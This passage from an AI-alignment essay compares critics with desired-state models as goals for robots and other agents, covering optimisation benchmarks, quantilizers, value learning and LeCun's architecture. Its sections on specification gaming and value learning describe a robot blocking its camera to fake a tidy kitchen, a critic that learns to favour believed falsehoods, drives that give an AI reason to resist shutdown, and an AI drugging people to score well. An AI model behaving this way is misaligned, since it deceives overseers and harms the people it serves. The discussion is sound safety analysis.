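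*Learning Design-Score Manifold to Guide Diffusion Models for Offline Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares 24 methods on five of the tasks. The table shows a selection. DDOM, from *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2023), is a successor to MINs that uses a diffusion model, the type of model behind most image generators. COMs trains a critic to give low scores to unfamiliar designs, and RaM-ListNet trains one to rank designs instead of predicting their scores. ManGO, Zhou and colleagues' own method, is a diffusion model that learns designs and scores together, so it can generate a design for a given score or estimate the score of a given design.

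| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF Bind 8 | TF Bind 10 | Mean rank of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the training data | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 | – |
| Gradient ascent on a critic | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 13.6 |
| MINs (generator) | 0.906 | 0.939 | 0.464 | 0.910 | 0.633 | 15.0 |
| DDOM (generator) | 0.908 | 0.930 | 0.452 | 0.913 | 0.616 | 16.6 |
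| COMs (cautious critic) | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 11.5 |
| RaM-ListNet (ranking critic) | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.517 | 0.981 | 0.670 | 4.2 |
| ManGO, choosing among its own samples | 0.968 | 0.969 | 0.543 | 0.985 | 0.679 | 1.4 |

On the two robot tasks, gradient ascent ended with designs worse than its best starting design, while the generators produced better ones. This is the failure we would expect from the argument against critics. On the other three tasks, gradient ascent beat both generators. In the TF Bind tasks, every sequence of DNA letters is a possible design, so a search can't produce an invalid one. A well-trained critic beat both generators on all five tasks, which suggests that much of the weakness is in naive critics rather than critics in general.

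The benchmark also makes risky methods look better than they are, because each method generates 128 designs and the table lists only the best result. An engineer can build several designs and discard the failures, but a robot that has to act on a single target gets a typical sample.

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) notes that critic-based methods depend on the critic being reliable on the designs the search visits. Recent work therefore uses a generator to control where the search goes. In *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization*, Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026) keep a trained generator and critic fixed and adjust only the performance targets fed to the generator. They compute how changing those targets would alter the generated design and hence its predicted score, and follow that gradient from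 several random starting points. They reject designs that break physical limits, and keep the existing design if none passes. The method gave the best results on shaping laser pulses for nuclear fusion and on scheduling work in data centres, and had the best average rank on four Design-Bench tasks. They say that the generator reduces exploitation of the critic, but do not claim that it prevents it entirely.

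### Why the most probable state can be a bad target

An agent that searches for the state with the highest $\log p^*(s)$ is using a critic again, with log-probability as the score. This does no harm when the agent is choosing among three places for a mug, and it picks the drying rack. But with images, which consist of thousands of numbers, the most probable state can look nothing like a typical one.

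A bell curve in many dimensions shows why. If we draw 1,000 independent numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density of a point at distance $r$ from the origin is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$. The densest point is therefore the origin, where every number is zero. But the squares of the numbers average about 1, so $r^2$ is about 1,000 and a typical sample lies about $\sqrt{1000}\approx 32$ units from the origin, with nearly all samples between 29 and 35. The origin is about $e^{500}$ times as dense as a typical sample, yet samples practically never land near it because the region around it has so little volume compared with the region further out. If the numbers were the brightness of pixels around an average grey, the densest image would be a blank grey square.

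Learned models can also give high densities to inputs unlike their training data. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that several kinds of generative model, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. Samples from the models didn't show house numbers. Joan Serrà and colleagues found in 2019 that the densities depend strongly on an image's complexity, with simpler images scoring higher. Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh argued in 2020 that even a perfect density model can't reliably identify unusual inputs, because describing the same data with different coordinates can change which points are densest.

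A search for the highest $\log p^*$ over kitchen images could therefore end at a smooth, nearly empty scene. If the robot could make the kitchen match that scene, it might throw away the owner's belongings, since an empty counter is simpler than a tidy one. An agent that samples from the same model would get a picture that looks like the training photographs. Both agents use the same model, so the protection comes from sampling, not from storing the goal as a distribution.

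In practice, generators often fall somewhere between the two. Many diffusion models use *classifier-free guidance*, which Luna Gutierrez and colleagues write as

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(\varnothing)+w\,\big(\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big),$$

where $\epsilon(c)$ is the network's estimate of the noise in an image given the context $c$, and $\epsilon(\varnothing)$ is its estimate without any context. Setting $w=1$ gives ordinary sampling. Designers often choose a higher $w$, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes the context and makes pictures fit the instruction better. A robot whose subgoals come from a strongly guided generator isn't sampling faithfully from $p^*$, and it gives up some of the protection.

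### Quantilizers and a limit on harm

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a compromise between sampling and maximising. It needs a trusted distribution $p$ over actions, such as the distribution of what careful people do in the same situation. The agent ranks the actions by a score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their probabilities under $p$. With $q=1$ it ignores the score and samples from $p$. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximiser.

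Selecting the top fraction $q$ makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $h(a)$ is the harm that action $a$ does, and harm is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[h]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_p[h].$$

At $q=0.01$, expected harm rises by a factor of at most 100, however bad the score is, even if an enemy designed it. In the kitchen example, where the critic wrongly gives a high score to one plan in 10,000, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ chooses such a plan at most 1% of the time, while a search over 100,000 plans chooses one almost every time.

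Best-of-$n$ sampling follows a similar rule. The chance that any of $n$ samples is bad is at most $n$ times the chance for one sample, so a robot that picks its favourite of four generated subgoals can at most quadruple its risk. Limits on KL divergence, which language-model developers often use, protect much less against rare disasters. Raising a plan's probability from one in 10,000 to one in ten takes a KL divergence of only about 0.6 nats. A quantilizer with $q=0.5$ has a slightly larger divergence, about 0.7 nats, but can at most double the plan's probability.

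The bound has several conditions. The trusted distribution must have low expected harm, but a neural network that imitates careful people may give some probability to things they would never do. The harm of an action must also stay the same when a machine does it. One person who skips the washing-up for an evening does little damage, but the same choice in a million kitchens at once could do much more. The bound also applies only to a single decision. If a robot makes two choices in a row with $q=0.01$, a particular harmful pair of actions can become 10,000 times as likely.

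Choosing from the top 1% of actions also reduces performance. If only one action in a million solves the problem, the agent will almost never choose it. Other agents that aim for "enough" instead of the maximum face a similar trade-off.

For an agent with a desired-state model, the trusted distribution is usually over states rather than actions. The owner's photographs may show only harmless kitchens, but people got those kitchens that way by tidying normally, and the agent might use other means. The bound limits how often the agent picks a bad kitchen as its target, but not how much harm it does while reaching the target.

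### Faking the target state

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In a well-known case from 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people which of two video clips looked better. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only seemed to be holding the ball.

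An agent can do the same to a desired state. The robot compares its target with a camera image, or with an encoder's output for that image, rather than with the kitchen itself. It can reduce the difference by tidying up, but also by moving the clutter out of view, blocking part of the lens, or finding an odd arrangement that the encoder confuses with the target. Sampling doesn't prevent this, because the agent can exploit the comparison even when the target is good.

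How likely a robot is to exploit a desired-state model depends on how it learned to reach its targets. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper network that directly provides its training signal, and that the risk also depends on how capable the system is. A policy rewarded for matching the encoded target is trained this way, so the reward reinforces any behaviour that fools the encoder during training. A planner that minimises the distance to a goal image, such as V-JEPA 2-AC, selects for the same kind of error when it acts, although its short rollouts limit what it can find.

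A policy trained by imitation on relabelled goals gets no reward for matching a goal. If the arm blocked the camera in a few of the training recordings, the policy may learn this as one way to make the counter look clear, but imitation doesn't reward it for finding better tricks. Further training by reinforcement learning would reward it for finding them.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that maximise a fixed score for outcomes, regardless of how those outcomes come about. A robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary score would rearrange the world to maximise that score, probably with terrible results. The paper proves that under certain conditions, almost any fixed score for outcomes leads a capable enough agent to catastrophe, defined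 as doing worse than a threshold no higher than the best result an uninformed agent could expect. The designer could avoid this by supplying information about what people want, but the amount needed is impractically large. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount also avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

A policy that does everything it can to match one picture is maximizing a score of this type, which is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The picture doesn't show the rest of the house, so the concern also applies to pursuing a sampled target. It applies less to policies that imitate people, because Marklund and colleagues' result is about objectives based on outcomes, and imitation is based on the actions themselves.

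### When the sample itself is bad

Sampling keeps rare errors rare but doesn't remove them. Suppose one in 10,000 kitchens the model generates has a plastic bowl on a lit stove. A robot that tidies three times a day would draw this target about once in nine years, but a fleet of 10,000 such robots would draw it about three times a day. A robot that draws the bad target pursues it exactly as it would a good one, and a more capable policy is more likely to reach it.

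A critic can help here if the agent uses it to reject targets rather than to pick the best one. Suppose the robot discards the tenth of its samples that the critic rates lowest and draws at random from the rest. This is a quantilizer with $q=0.9$, so even if the critic's rating of the bowl is completely wrong, the chance of that target rises by at most about 11%. If the critic ranks the picture in the bottom tenth, the chance falls to zero.

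## Does a desired-state model capture what people value better than a critic does?

A goal that is hard to exploit is still of little use if it leaves out what people care about. Two arguments suggest that a model of desired states would leave out less than a critic. One is that human goals are more like a picture of an ideal than a scoring rule. The other is that a model of states learns from images and text, which are full of detail, while a critic learns from a series of single numbers.

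### Cathedrals and rockets

Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (February 2026) describes utility functions as global but shallow and goal-models as local but deep. A utility function is global because it gives a number for any state of the world. To do that, it usually relies on simple features that exist in almost every state, such as how much of each good a person consumes or how well off each individual is.

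Ngo contrasts this with the goal of building a great cathedral. The architect has a sense of the ideal, including how its parts fit together, and no sum of simple features captures that ideal. The architect may be unable to say how far a given cathedral falls short, or whether a 30% chance of one is better than a 50% chance of another. Ngo thinks these are the wrong questions, because great architects refuse to compromise and keep moving towards a single vision.

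Critics can have depth too, though. Utility functions in economics are simple partly because people have to write them down and reason about them. A neural critic can take in a whole photograph, as Kee and colleagues' tidiness network does, and respond to how the objects in it fit together. "Local" also needs qualifying when the goal is a learned distribution. Such a model does assign a number to a ruined kitchen, but the number means little because no training example resembled it.

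Ngo compares the architect to a rocket fixed on a target. The rocket keeps checking whether it is on course and corrects its path, without calculating how bad it would be to miss to the left or right. This comparison draws on Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), which divides optimisation into two types. A selection process can try any of the options, gets feedback on each, and outputs the best one it finds. A controller gets only one path through the world, and each step affects what it can do next. *Control vs Selection* (2024) illustrates selection with a device that teleports its user to any point in space and back. The user could find a target by trying different points, but a heat-seeking missile has to steer.

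A controller doesn't have to represent a utility function. A thermostat stores a target temperature, but Demski imagines more complex controllers in which no single part represents the target, and thinks plants are like this. A guided missile may have a simple world model and still calculate its path from a formula, without comparing options. But Demski also wrote that the best way known to build a very powerful controller was to put a search inside it, as chess programs do. Robots like DreamZero now handle varied tasks without comparing futures, although their training was a search through possible network weights.

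Ngo accepts that steering works best close to the goal. A chief executive can steer a company, but a high-school student who wants to become one has to choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. One commenter thought even the student's choice was control in Demski's sense, because the student gets to try only one career. A dancer would come closer to selection by learning six dances, performing them all for a coach, and keeping the one the coach liked best.

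If people choose between plans, they need criteria, and Ngo suggests that these come from identity. People see themselves in certain ways, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful", and pick goals and plans that fit. The outermost process would then be steering too. Ngo adds that people protect their identities by avoiding evidence against them. A robot that blocks its own camera so that the counter looks clear has the same fault, so this part of the analogy is as much a warning about goal-models as an argument for them.

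Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate", partly because he isn't sure what a world model is. Defining one as a distribution over observations seems to him like defining a parliament as a distribution over laws, which is technically correct but omits the disagreement and bargaining that determine which laws pass. He suspects that a world model consists of many partial models that sometimes conflict, and he wants to know how they reach a consensus. By that standard, $p^*(s\mid c)$ describes a goal-model's output but not how it works.

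### Keeping the reasons behind a goal

One reply to Ngo's essay compares a utility function to a table of a program's inputs and outputs, and a goal-model to the program itself, which contains more than the table. The reply draws on a distinction from the philosopher Gottlob Frege: "morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but they pick it out in different ways. Given a goal-model, we can often work out a ranking of outcomes, at least for the part of the world where we want to act.

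The commenter expects the difference to matter most when an agent's concepts change. Suppose a cook keeps meat in a sealed cupboard because he believes bad air spoils it, then learns that bacteria are responsible. A cook who knows the cupboard was meant to stop people falling ill can switch to a refrigerator, but one who has only a ranking of cupboards by how well they keep out bad air has no basis for choosing a new way to store meat. Alignment researchers call this kind of change an *ontological crisis*. The commenter thinks an agent needs something like a goal-model to handle these crises in general, though some simple cases can be handled without one.

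A distribution over desired states may not include the reasons those states are desired, which an agent may need when circumstances change. A model trained on photographs of tidy kitchens can show the cereal on its shelf without representing why it belongs there. If the robot moves to a home with mice, where cereal needs a sealed tin, it can't infer that from the model. A language model trained on text about food storage might be able to, and a designer could use it either to describe a target state or to score a plan.

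Another reader asked where identities come from, and why people prefer some to others. One answer was that people choose new identities to fit their previous ones, and that the earliest choices depend on what earned neurochemical rewards in the past. A sufficiently established identity can withstand a lot of negative reward, as when people endure torture without giving it up. Others suggested loyalty to a group with similar values, and the effort already put into an identity, such as a mathematician's years of training in one field. If the first answer is right, a goal-model may replace the value function in the finished agent, but reward still shapes the goal during training.

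### What a critic learns from reward

Skade, in *[Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026), imagines a chatbot with three parts. An actor proposes a reply, and a model predicts how the user will respond. A critic uses the model's internal activity to predict the reward, which people give when a reply seems harmless, helpful and honest. If the predicted reward is low, the actor looks for a better reply.

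If two functions predict the reward equally well, training is more likely to find the one that is simpler for a neural network. At first the critic might only check whether the model predicts that the user will say "great" or "amazing". Later it could learn to lower the score when a reply contradicts what the model represents as true, which would reward a form of honesty. But the model also represents what the user believes. Comparing the reply with those beliefs is about as simple and predicts reward better, because users reward falsehoods they believe and sometimes punish truths they think are wrong. The critic therefore learns to favour replies the user will believe.

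Skade cautions that a real critic would probably be messier than this. Current language models also work differently, since they first learn from human text and don't have separate actors, models and critics. Skade thinks this early learning from human text probably explains much of why they are mostly nice.

The answer depends largely on whether an AI thinks in concepts like ours. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, many kinds of mind, including humans and AIs, will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. For example, an alien looking at Earth would probably notice the cluster of objects we call trees. Skade is less confident that this holds for kindness, helpfulness and honour, which may depend on how human brains work.

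A reader commenting on *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, the alignment forum version of Skade's text, pointed out that the natural abstraction hypothesis applies mainly to the world model. If natural abstractions exist, they are structures in the environment, and any good model of the environment will reflect them. A critic is trained to model the reward instead. It inherits many of the world model's concepts because it takes the world model's output as input, but its training doesn't require it to combine them into a concept that people would recognise. It could learn an abstraction from the reward itself, but a reward provides little to learn from because it is a single number, compared with the 196,608 numbers in a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels.

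A second commenter replied that single numbers can add up to a lot of information over the course of training, especially if a capable judge provides them. Developers increasingly have a language model judge answers against written criteria, which can include ethical standards, instead of only recording which answer people prefer. Earlier training on human text also pushes the system towards human concepts. The commenter considered this a step in the right direction, but not enough to justify optimism.

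### Modelling states does not settle which ones people want

The argument about rich data supports world models, which describe how things are. To see how far it extends to desired-state models, suppose that someone goes through kitchen images and marks the ones they want. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of the marked images is

$$p^*(s\mid c)=\frac{p(s\mid c)\;\Pr(\text{wanted}\mid s,c)}{\Pr(\text{wanted}\mid c)},$$

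where $p(s\mid c)$ is how common state $s$ is among all the images for context $c$. A network can learn this first factor, which describes what kitchens look like, from millions of unlabelled pictures. The second factor is a score between 0 and 1 for each state, which is what a critic provides. Unlabelled pictures don't help to determine it, except by supplying better concepts in which to express it, and a critic that reads a good world model gets those concepts too.

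Examples provide more information about a goal than ratings do. Suppose that only one in a million random arrangements of a kitchen is tidy. Among all the definitions of "tidy" that are this narrow, only about one in a million would include the arrangement in a given photograph, so a photograph of a tidy kitchen provides about 20 bits of information about what "tidy" means. Asking whether a random arrangement is tidy provides about 0.00002 bits on average, because the answer is almost always no. Chatbot developers get more information per question by asking about sensible answers, but a choice between two answers can't provide more than one bit. However, designers can also train a critic on examples, as VICE does with its classifier, so the advantage comes from the data and not from using a desired-state model.

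Skade's problem with honesty also applies to the generator. If some of the answers people approve are convincing falsehoods, a generator trained on approved answers learns to produce them too. When sampled, it produces them about as rarely as they appear in the data, but like the critic, it has learned what people approve of instead of the honesty its designers meant to teach.

Skade raises another problem. Even if the critic measured helpfulness perfectly, it is unclear what helpfulness would imply for an AI that could reshape the world, because helpfulness is a property of actions in familiar situations. Skade discusses *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they were wiser and had reflected for longer, as far as the different ways of working that out agree. There are no examples of such a future, so a desired-state model would have to extrapolate as far from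 its training examples as a critic would.

A commenter replied that developers will more likely aim for AI that follows instructions, which is a simpler target than extrapolated volition. Skade agreed that nobody should aim for extrapolated volition now, but said the problems with how critics learn also apply to instruction-following. A critic that measures whether a plan follows an instruction as intended is hard to specify, and one that predicts whether the person will like the result is simpler and earns more reward.

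### Choosing a goal from what the agent already knows

A designer could let a system learn about the world first and then choose one of its concepts as the goal. Herd (2023), in *Human preferences as RL critic values*, argues that a critic is a good place to set that goal. Once the AI understands the world fairly well, but is still under human control, its designers would prompt it to think about human flourishing. While it does, they would strengthen the connections from all the active parts of the network to the critic, so that the critic gives this concept the highest value. The concept comes from the world model, so the designers don't have to build it up from rewards.

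Herd bases the proposal on neuroscience. If a red light always comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets food, the mouse's dopamine system starts responding to the light and stops responding to the food. If food follows the light only half the time, the light triggers roughly half as much dopamine. This is how a critic learns in reinforcement learning. Herd suggests that human preferences, even for abstractions such as freedom, work the same way, although the precise experiments used animals and simple rewards.

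A commenter objected that the critic does not contain all of a person's values. Heroin would strongly excite the commenter's reward system, but it would be wrong to say they prefer it. The actor stores their aversion to heroin, a habit learned over a lifetime. Someone who could examine only the reward circuitry would get the commenter's values wrong.

Herd agreed that both parts hold some of the information, but argued that the critic's estimates determine what people do when they think before they act. A person who imagines taking heroin also imagines withdrawal and a ruined life, and the critic gives those a very low value. If the consequences never come to mind, the critic's high estimate for the drug itself determines the choice. Herd cared most about whether designers can reprogram the critic once the actor and world model have learned enough. The exchange also blurs the reward and the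 critic, which are separate in an artificial agent. The reward for heroin is fixed, but a learned critic can predict what comes after it.

Herd later grouped this plan with similar ones under the name "goals selected from learned knowledge". One of the others redirects a search process that researchers find inside a trained network, and another gives a language-model agent its goal in words. Herd compares the approach to teaching an alien what kindness means. If we showed it many examples, it might learn a related but wrong idea, such as charity with a negative connotation. If we could read its mind, we could wait until it was thinking about kindness and tell it that this was what we meant.

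DALL-E-Bot does something similar with a desired-state model, using a prompt to pick out one kind of picture from everything its image generator has learned. The prompt lists the objects but doesn't mention tidiness, so the robot relies on web pictures of cutlery usually being neat. A critic can therefore use concepts from a rich world model, and a desired-state model can still depend on patterns in its data that nobody chose as a goal.

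Herd acknowledges that designers may pick the wrong concept, or one whose meaning shifts as the network keeps learning. A commenter added that published methods for steering a network through its internal concepts usually work about 70% of the time on unfamiliar behaviour.

#### Finding a person's goals inside a world model

The 2022 proposal *Finding Goals in the World Model* tries to avoid having people pick the concept. It assumes an AI with a world model trained only to predict observations. If the AI knows a lot about its human operator, the world model must contain information about how the operator would act in many situations. One program searches the world model for processes that behave like agents and identifies the operator among them. Another works out which utility function $U$ best explains the operator's behaviour, by giving each candidate a weight proportional to

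$$2^{-K(U)}\cdot 2^{\,g(U)}.$$

Here $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$, and $g(U)$ measures how skilfully the operator pursues it. If one in $2^{20}$ random policies would do at least as well as the operator, as measured by $U$, then $g(U)=20$.

The formula is meant to separate people's goals from their mistakes. Suppose a simple utility function takes 100 bits and gives the operator a skill of 20. A second one takes 130 bits and gives a skill of 30, because it includes exceptions that treat every lapse as a deliberate choice. Their weights are $2^{-80}$ and $2^{-100}$, so the simple function is about a million times as likely, and the lapses count as mistakes.

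The proposal's search for agents might also find chess programs or evolution, which have simpler goals than people and pursue them more skilfully. Humans may not resemble maximisers of any utility function they would endorse. And nobody knew how to identify the separate computations inside a neural network, even in principle. The three researchers tried the idea only on a very small example and listed their doubts in an update. One now thought the main problem was that parts of the system could develop goals of their own, and another no longer expected this kind of AI to lead to general intelligence.

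The proposal takes the AI's goal from a world model and stores it as a utility function, which the AI then maximises. An AI can therefore learn about values from rich data with either way of representing its goal.

### The dispute over LeCun's critic

LeCun's architecture has a world model and a critic that predicts a fixed intrinsic cost. LeCun wrote that such an AI could be controllable and empathetic. He suggested that the intrinsic cost could include hunger, pain and curiosity, as well as social terms, such as one that lowers the cost when the agent perceives joy in nearby people. Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to write a cost that would make an AI controllable and empathetic.

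Hunger, pain and curiosity give an AI reasons to resist control, because it can't satisfy them once it is switched off. Human employees have these drives too, but most also care about other people for their own sake, so the outcome depends on the social terms in the AI's intrinsic cost. LeCun described these terms only briefly, so Byrnes filled in a plausible way to build them. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame for how happy the people in it seem. A network learns to predict the ratings, then the designers freeze it and add it to the intrinsic cost.

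Byrnes then imagines, as an illustration rather than a prediction, that the AI straps people into beds and gives them endless heroin until they are so delirious that they keep thanking it. The frozen network might rate this very highly. The ratings have to generalise from the labelled frames to everything the AI will ever see, and the critic's predictions have to generalise to every plan it will ever consider. In both cases, the AI searches for whatever scores well, so it tends to find the errors. It might even make films of happy people and adjust the textures until its own network rates them as highly as possible.

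A reader noted that the cost module probably receives the world model's encodings rather than raw video. Byrnes thought this might make labelling harder. If someone feels physically good but is psychologically distressed, the right label depends on which of these the encoding represents, and people can't read encodings. Byrnes also asked how a fixed cost module could work when the encodings keep changing as the world model learns. A desired-state model would have the same problem if it stored its targets as encodings rather than as pictures or sentences, because a vector that meant "tidy kitchen" last month might mean something else after more training.

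A desired-state model would only partly avoid the heroin case. A generator trained on pictures of contented people would seldom produce a picture of people strapped to beds, so the AI would be less likely to have that scene as its target. But if the target were a picture of people smiling at home, the AI could still match it by drugging them without strapping them down.

#### Leventov's changes and Byrnes's reply

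*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Leventov, 2023) proposes two additions to the hierarchical version of LeCun's architecture. The first, an "Altruism Controller", would record how much social and selfish costs usually contribute to plans in each kind of situation. For example, a robot normally opens a cupboard for practical reasons, but its plan for a whole day should depend mostly on whether people end the day happy. If selfish costs dominated the day's plan, the controller would make the robot plan again. The second addition would give the critic separate parts that check whether a plan meets the standards of ethics, epistemology, science and other disciplines.

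Leventov admitted that the controller could fail, that people disagree about these disciplines, and that the project might need to be as large as the Manhattan Project. He was also unsure whether a network could learn an abstract discipline by imitation. Byrnes replied that he had no idea what code to write. Even if only one person's opinion counted, and she was certain what it means for a plan to follow good philosophy or game theory, he could not see how to turn that into a program.

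Leventov's answer, *Aligning an H-JEPA agent via training* (2023), removes the cost module altogether. A powerful language model writes a plan for an imaginary situation, then criticises and revises it with one textbook after another in front of it, until the plan stops changing. The robot's planner learns from a large number of these plans. It generates a sequence of encoded states and actions,

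$$z=[s_0,a_1,s_1,a_2,\dots,s_N],$$

while related networks translate between encoded plans and written explanations. The training method teaches the planner to sample good plans in proportion to how good they are, using only the examples. The goal is then a learned distribution over desired courses of events, so Leventov's solution to the problem with LeCun's critic was to replace it with something close to a desired-state model.

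This gives Byrnes a procedure that a programmer could start on, but it moves the difficulty to the language model, which must already be aligned and must apply the textbooks correctly. Leventov notes that the model might think in alien ways that its explanations don't reveal. A commenter asked why anyone with an aligned language model would use it to train a robot planner that is harder to interpret. Leventov had concluded that the design would be worthwhile only if language models can be aligned but are seriously limited by their lack of contact with the physical world, which he considered unlikely.

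LeCun has rejected the idea that alignment is a problem to solve once and for all. He compares it to making turbojets and cars safe, which engineers did through continual refinement. Byrnes worries that the failures he describes come from plans unlike anything in the tests, so refinement may come too late.

### Inspecting a target before the agent acts

Probably the clearest practical advantage of a desired state is that people can check it before the agent acts. If a robot shows its owner a picture of the kitchen with the coffee grinder in a cupboard, an owner who wants the grinder left out can stop it. A score of 0.9 for a plan doesn't show what the robot is about to do. But this advantage depends on the agent having a readable picture, and agents with critics can have one too. If the world model can turn its predictions into images, a planner that uses a critic can show the future it expects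 from its preferred plan. That picture also includes any side effects the world model predicts, which a picture of the target leaves out.

A critic is easier to test in another way, because people can give it any state and read the score. With a generator, they see only the states it happens to sample. If it produces a dangerous target once in 10,000 samples, someone would have to look through about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. Checking each target before the robot acts on it avoids this problem, but if the robot generates a new subgoal every four seconds, there is little time to check.

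Both designs at least make it clear where the goal is. Byrnes thinks it is useful to keep the critic and the world model separate, even if researchers can't read the numbers inside either, because they know what each part does and how it is trained. A commenter replied that the labels can mislead, since the critic and the actor may each develop their own world models, and the main world model can end up encoding values. A separate desired-state model has the same benefit and weakness. DreamZero uses a single network to generate both the future and the actions, so it has no separate goal to examine.

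Encoded targets are the hardest to inspect. Leventov plans to have a network translate them into text, but a network that learns to explain plans may learn to write convincing explanations for bad ones. He suggests training the network on the language model's rejected drafts as examples of what to avoid. Similarly, a decoder that turns encodings into pictures can fill in a plausible kitchen where the encoding contains little detail.

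Even a perfect picture omits much of what people value. Skade quotes a list by the philosopher William Frankena that includes freedom, mutual affection, experiences of achievement and a just distribution of goods, none of which is reliably visible in a photograph. Consent is especially hard to capture, because a patient who asked for morphine and one who refused it can look exactly the same, resting in bed with a drip. They differ in what they said and understood beforehand, which a description of the present moment leaves out unless it includes a record of the past.

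A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that the AI should instead predict how people would judge the future if asked before it acts, assuming they knew what that future contained and nobody had manipulated them. Their judgement would cover what happened along the way, including any violation of consent. Byrnes agreed that this was better than rating how happy people look. A desired-state model could include consent if its states were written descriptions with a history, such as "the patient asked for morphine and received it". The owner could then read and approve the target, but the robot would still need a reliable way to find out whether the patient had asked.

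## How does a desired-state agent handle conflicts, unreachable goals, side effects and correction?

Even if an owner approves a picture of the finished kitchen, someone else in the house may want a different result, or a burst pipe may make both impossible. The robot may also break something while working, or carry on after the owner wants it to stop. Agents with critics face the same problems. The agent's training data and how it uses what it learned often matter more here than whether it stores a score or a distribution.

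### Combining two people's goals

Suppose two people share the kitchen and each has a desired-state model. The models rate two arrangements, X and Y, as follows. The ratings are rescaled probabilities, so they don't have to add up to one.

| | First person | Second person | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.455 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Multiplying the ratings ranks Y, which both people find tolerable, above X, which one person loves and the other can't stand, while averaging them ranks X higher. A critic can use either rule by adding the logarithms of the ratings, which ranks states in the same order as multiplying, or by adding the raw ratings, which ranks them in the same order as averaging.

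Averages also depend on the scale of each person's ratings. If the first person's ratings are divided by three, to 0.3 for X and 0.1 for Y, the average switches to favouring Y, by 0.20 to 0.155. The product favours Y ten to one on either scale. But multiplication gives each person something close to a veto. If the second model rates X at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the product for X falls a hundredfold, and a network can easily make an error of that size when estimating small probabilities.

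Multiplication can also produce a compromise that nobody wants. Suppose the desired temperatures of the two coffee drinkers from earlier follow bell curves of equal width centred on 5°C and 65°C. The product peaks at 35°C, which is lukewarm coffee. Once rescaled to add up to one, the product looks like any other confident target. Before rescaling, its total is tiny because the two curves barely overlap, so a designer could have the agent ask for guidance whenever the total is that small. Sampling from the average of the two curves instead gives iced coffee half the time and hot coffee the other half. That suits people who can take turns, but not people who have to share one result, such as the temperature of a room.

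The result also depends on whether the agent combines its goals or the routes it has planned for each goal. Abel and Ho imagine a rat near one big cheese and two small ones, one blue and one pink. The best route to the big cheese and the blue one bends one way, and the best route to the big cheese and the pink one bends the other way. Averaging the two routes can send the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. If the rat combines the goals first and then plans, it collects all three.

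A robot makes the rat's mistake if it averages the movements for two target pictures instead of working from one picture that satisfies both. An agent with critics can make a similar mistake by adding the Q-functions for two goals. Each Q-function estimates the return if the agent pursues that goal alone from the next step onward, so the sum can be higher than the total return any single policy can achieve. Adding the rewards and learning a new value function avoids this.

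### When every desired state is out of reach

Suppose a pipe bursts and floods the kitchen. The floor is wet in every state the robot can reach within the hour, but its model was trained only on photographs of dry, tidy kitchens. The model still gives each wet state a log-probability, perhaps −9,000 with the food lifted onto the table and −8,950 with the food floating, which ranks the floating food higher. Its training provides no basis for that ranking, and the difference could come from the lighting. Even a perfect model would reflect only how rare each kind of flood is in the photographs, not how harmful it is.

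A robot that samples its target from a model of desired states may get a picture of a dry kitchen even if it can't dry the kitchen. Its goal-conditioned policy was trained only on goals reached in recordings, so its response to an impossible goal is hard to predict. It also hasn't been trained to report that a goal is impossible.

Critics often do better because of their training data. The tidiness network described at the start learned from tables at every stage of disorder, so it can rank a bad table above a worse one. A critic trained only on nearly perfect tables would have the same problem as the desired-state model.

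A designer can give the desired-state model similar help by including the current state in its context and training it on what people achieve from bad starting points. For a flooded kitchen, the model might then show the food on the table and towels by the door, which the robot can manage. But this target no longer shows a dry kitchen. If each new target is only a few seconds ahead, the robot may keep mopping while the pipe keeps leaking, although every step is a reasonable response to what it sees. A robot that lets the kitchen deteriorate also gets easier targets. The designer could keep the long-term target too and choose the nearby target that best leads to it, but that requires judging which states lead to which, as a critic does. These predictions are based on how such models learn, not on experiments.

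*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent that works out what it can reach before it accepts a goal. The agent keeps several running totals, and its goal is a region of acceptable values for their averages, called an aspiration. For example, a shopper might aspire to buy ten apples and oranges in any mix for at most one euro each. The agent doesn't combine the totals into one score, so the region must include any trade-offs between fruit and money.

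To find out what is possible, the agent works backwards from the end of the task. The set of average totals that it can still achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

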